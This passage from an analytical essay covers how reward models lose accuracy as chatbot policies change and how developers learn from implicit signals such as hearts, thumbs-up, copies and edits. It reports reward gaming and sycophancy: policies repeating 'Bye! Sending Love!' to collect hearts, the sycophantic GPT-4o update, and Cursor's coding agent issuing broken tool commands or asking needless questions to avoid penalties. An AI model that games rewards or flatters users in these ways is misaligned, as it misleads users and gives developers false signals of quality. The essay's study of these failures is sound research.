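Bai and colleagues think the accuracy falls because good replies are harder to tell apart than poor ones. Unfamiliar outputs seem a less likely cause, because the final reward model had trained on all three kinds of comparison.

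The newer comparisons helped. Anthropic trained one policy on the 44,000 early comparisons and another on about 15,000 from each stage, with otherwise identical settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of weekly updates, because the mixed data also included the best-of-several replies. Bai and colleagues also suspect that their crowdworkers got better at the task during the project, which would favour the later data.

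Meta collected 14 weekly batches of comparisons for Llama 2, starting with 5,561 comparisons and ending with 249,356. According to *Llama 2* (2023), a reward model can quickly lose accuracy when the policy's outputs change, so the team gathered comparisons from its latest models before each new round of training. The paper bases its claim about lost accuracy on earlier research rather than its own measurements.

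As Llama 2 improved, raters more often found the two outputs about equally good, which lowers the reward model's accuracy even if the model itself doesn't change. Meta's helpfulness model agreed with raters on 81 percent of the pairs where one output was significantly better, but on only 55 percent of those where raters were unsure or saw a negligible difference. Its accuracy would be 68 percent on an equal mix of these two kinds of pairs, and 60 percent if four fifths of the pairs were near-ties.

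Anthropic discarded comparisons when crowdworkers were unsure, which can exaggerate estimated differences in reward. Suppose 40 percent of raters clearly prefer A, 20 percent clearly prefer B, and the other 40 percent are unsure but would split evenly if they had to choose. A would win 60 percent of the comparisons if everyone had to choose, but it wins 67 percent when the unsure raters are excluded. Excluding them raises the estimated reward difference from 0.41 to 0.69.

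Meta also found that a policy can lose abilities if it trains only on recent outputs. The third version of Llama 2, which trained only on the best outputs from the second, was worse at writing rhyming poems. The team then added the best outputs from all earlier versions, which fixed the problem.

### How quickly reward models lose accuracy

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, measured the loss of accuracy directly. They developed 15 versions of a Meta model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained four reward models, each on all the comparisons available by a certain date, and tested each one on batches from before and after that date. The table shows the reward models' accuracy on comparisons in which raters judged replies in existing conversations.

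| Latest training batch | Tested on 23 September 2024 batch | 18 October batch | 18 November batch | 29 December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model's accuracy fell from 72.5 percent on its own batch to 57.2 percent on a batch dated 25 days later. In a second set of comparisons, for which the raters themselves chatted with the characters, accuracy fell from 60.8 to 50.3 percent, about the same as guessing.

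Harder comparisons can't explain most of the drop, because the October model scored 55.7 percent on the November batch while the next model, which had trained on November data, scored 72.5 percent. But the conversations and the product changed along with the replies, so the table doesn't show how much of the drop came from unfamiliar replies alone.

A live test suggests that the conversations used in training matter too. Nie and colleagues trained one copy of a model on conversations with the latest version and another on conversations with older versions. Both copies wrote their own new replies during training. The first copy increased use among active users by 10.6 percent more than the second, and how often people used the product by 1.6 percent more.

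Regular retraining did not prevent over-optimisation. A reward-model measure based on user traffic predicted that version 12's replies would beat the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time, but a measure based on internal traffic predicted 43.7 percent. In a live test, use among active users fell by 2.9 percent. The team now aims for a predicted win rate of around 60 percent and treats anything above 65 percent as a warning. That threshold is based on only eight public releases, one of which clearly failed.

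### Feedback that users volunteer

Users' reactions are easy to collect, but few users react. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would react to a reply with a heart. Only about 0.1 percent of replies received a heart, and all the others were negative examples in the training data.

This taught the reward model to give low scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a response that refuses their request. Removing some of these examples hardly helped, so the team relied on a separate safety reward to offset the problem.

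Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often users gave hearts. A policy trained with a large weight on this score received 28 percent more hearts in a live test, or about 1,280 per million replies instead of the usual 1,000. But policies trained too heavily on the score repeated closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so a warm goodbye can get one without making the rest of the conversation better.

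A user who doesn't heart a reply may have disliked it, or may have liked it but not bothered to react. A day with no sales is similarly ambiguous if the shop didn't record whether the product was on the shelf.

### Separating approval from the decision to act

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to resolve this ambiguity with a method called ImplicitRM. They assume that a user copies an answer only if two things are true: the user approves of it, and is willing to act on that approval. If p is the chance of approval and t is the chance of acting, then

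P(copy) = p · t.

Suppose p is 0.6 and t is 0.1, so users copy 6 percent of answers. The other 94 percent fall into three groups:

- The user approved but didn't act. The chance of this, given that there was no copy, is 0.6 × 0.9 / 0.94, or 57 percent.
- The user disapproved but would have copied a good answer (4 percent).
- The user disapproved and wouldn't have copied any answer (38 percent).

ImplicitRM trains one model to estimate p from the prompt and answer, and another to estimate t. It uses the current estimates to calculate these three percentages for each uncopied answer, then retrains the first model to minimise

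−w · log p − (1 − w) · log(1 − p).

w is 1 for a copied answer. For an uncopied one, it is the chance that the user approved without acting, which is 0.57 in this example. The method updates t in a similar way and repeats the process. This closely resembles the EM method for substitute products, which divides sales among customers' possible first choices.

Wang and colleagues prove that the training objective is unbiased if the estimated group percentages are correct, but copy records alone can't establish that they are. If the chance that a user approves of an answer (p) is 0.6 and the chance that they copy an answer they approve of (t) is 0.1, users copy 6 percent of answers, and the chance that a user approved of an uncopied answer is 57 percent. If p is 0.1 and t is 0.6, users still copy 6 percent of answers, but the chance that a user approved of an uncopied one is only 4 percent. Swapping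 p and t never changes the probability of the records, so more records of the same kind can't establish which is which. If the models that estimate p and t start with equal estimates and train in the same way, both estimates end up at the square root of 0.06, or about 0.24.

Usage logs don't show whether a user who didn't copy an answer liked it. Developers could ask a random sample of these users. A shop has a similar problem when an item doesn't sell, but it can check its stock records to see whether the item was available.

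The researchers tested ImplicitRM on simulated feedback, not real user logs. They took three public datasets with known ratings, split the answers into good and bad at the median rating, and hid some of the approvals. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that a model's predictions explain.

| Dataset | Silence counted as disapproval | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
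|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement came from not treating silence as disapproval, a mistake that several older methods also avoid. The researchers then used the reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter policy and tested it on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. An AI judge rated 92.6 percent of the policy's answers safe when it was trained with ImplicitRM, 90.6 percent with the best competing method in that test, and 83.8 percent with the method that treated silence as disapproval.

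Wang and colleagues point out that people often copy factual answers but rarely copy small talk, however much they enjoy it. In their simulated data, though, the chance that a user acted depended on whether the answer was good, not on the type of conversation. The results therefore don't show whether ImplicitRM can distinguish an enjoyable chat from a poor factual answer when users copy neither.

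### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, in that it flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It also lists changes to memory and the use of newer data as possible contributors. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,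 the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

A thumbs-up records that a user liked a reply and chose to click, but not whether the reply was accurate, whether the advice worked out a week later, or whether the user would have been better off with a more candid answer.

OpenAI does not attribute the episode to unshown outputs, and its account suggests that the problem was favourable feedback on replies users had seen. Before the release, a small number of users tried the new model in an A/B test, which randomly assigns people to different versions, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and trusted the positive results. Collecting more of the same ratings wouldn't have solved this, because users can rate a reply highly even when it is sycophantic.

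### Signals that resemble a lost-sales indicator

A vote that both outputs are bad most closely matches a lost-sales indicator. Llama 2's safety data include similar information, because raters chose the better output and also recorded whether each was safe. Both outputs were unsafe in 35 percent of pairs and both were safe in 47 percent. In the other 18 percent, only the preferred output was safe. The raters' choices alone would not separate the first two groups. Recording safety separately also avoids the vote-splitting that a "neither" button can cause.

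The 35 percent figure doesn't apply to ordinary chats because Meta asked these raters to write prompts that might provoke unsafe answers. Meta also removed pairs in which the rater preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. A label marking both answers unsafe doesn't record what a good answer would have been.

In one part of their work, Nie and colleagues collected that missing information from raters, who wrote a replacement when both replies broke a character's instructions. The replacement may be an output that the policy would never have generated, but writing one takes more work than clicking a button, and it reflects one rater's idea of a good reply.

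Users' edits can provide similar information at no extra cost. If someone changes one line of a program that a model wrote, the new line shows at least part of what they wanted, whereas deleting the whole program shows only that they didn't keep it. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, uses people's interactions with its coding agent as training rewards. According to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's results, users kept the agent's edits 2.28 percent more often after this training, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent. Not every edit is a correction, though, because users may change good code when their plans change.

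The agent also sometimes avoided negative rewards by issuing broken commands to its tools or asking unnecessary questions instead of editing the code. If penalties apply only to completed edits, a policy can raise its score by making fewer edits.

A request to regenerate an answer is harder to interpret, because the user may have disliked the first answer or may want a second idea for a birthday present. Comparisons of the two answers also have selection bias, because only some users ask for a second one.

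Abandoned chats are even more ambiguous. Nie and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a user would send another message within ten minutes. In a chat with a fictional character, another message often means the user is enjoying it. But someone who asks how long to boil an egg may leave because the answer was all they needed, and someone who keeps writing may be complaining. The researchers found that user signals were noisy even after filtering, so they relied mainly on comparisons by paid raters. They used predictions of continued chats and thumbs-up reactions only to help select training examples.

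Code-completion tools often have to classify a missing response within seconds. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an experiment in which a plugin recorded a rejection if the programmer didn't press Tab within ten seconds or made another edit first. A programmer who stopped to answer the phone would be recorded as having rejected the suggestion.

Training on acceptances can also change which data are collected. Cursor reports that a new version of its completion model made 21 percent fewer suggestions and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions would have stayed about the same while programmers saw fewer unwanted ones. But programmers can't accept or reject a suggestion the model doesn't make, so the acceptance records won't reveal when it should have made one.

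### Who bears the cost of exploration

A newspaper seller who orders too many papers pays for the extra copies. Anthropic and Meta likewise paid people to read and compare uncertain answers, and Anthropic paid its raters more when generating several candidates slowed the chats. When developers explore on live users, however, any harm from a bad answer falls on the user who asked, while the developer and later users benefit from what the answer reveals.

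These tests can expose many people. Nie and colleagues typically test each version on 10 percent of traffic for a week. In Han and colleagues' study, each version received at least a million prompts. They included the version with the largest weight on hearts, although it had scored worse on helpfulness and safety in their earlier tests than the version without a reward for hearts.

Cursor releases an updated checkpoint of its coding agent every five hours. For its completion model, releasing a checkpoint and collecting data for the next training step takes one and a half to two hours. This keeps the feedback close to the current policy and avoids errors from simulating users, but it leaves less time to find problems before release. Testing a coding-agent checkpoint for a week would span more than 30 release cycles.

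After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI planned to let some users volunteer to test new models before general release. Volunteers can agree to the risk, but they may be more enthusiastic or experienced than other users, so their reactions may not be typical.

Developers may also find it hard to estimate how much exploration harms users. If someone follows bad medical advice from a chatbot and never comes back, the log may contain only the finished conversation, perhaps with a thumbs-up.
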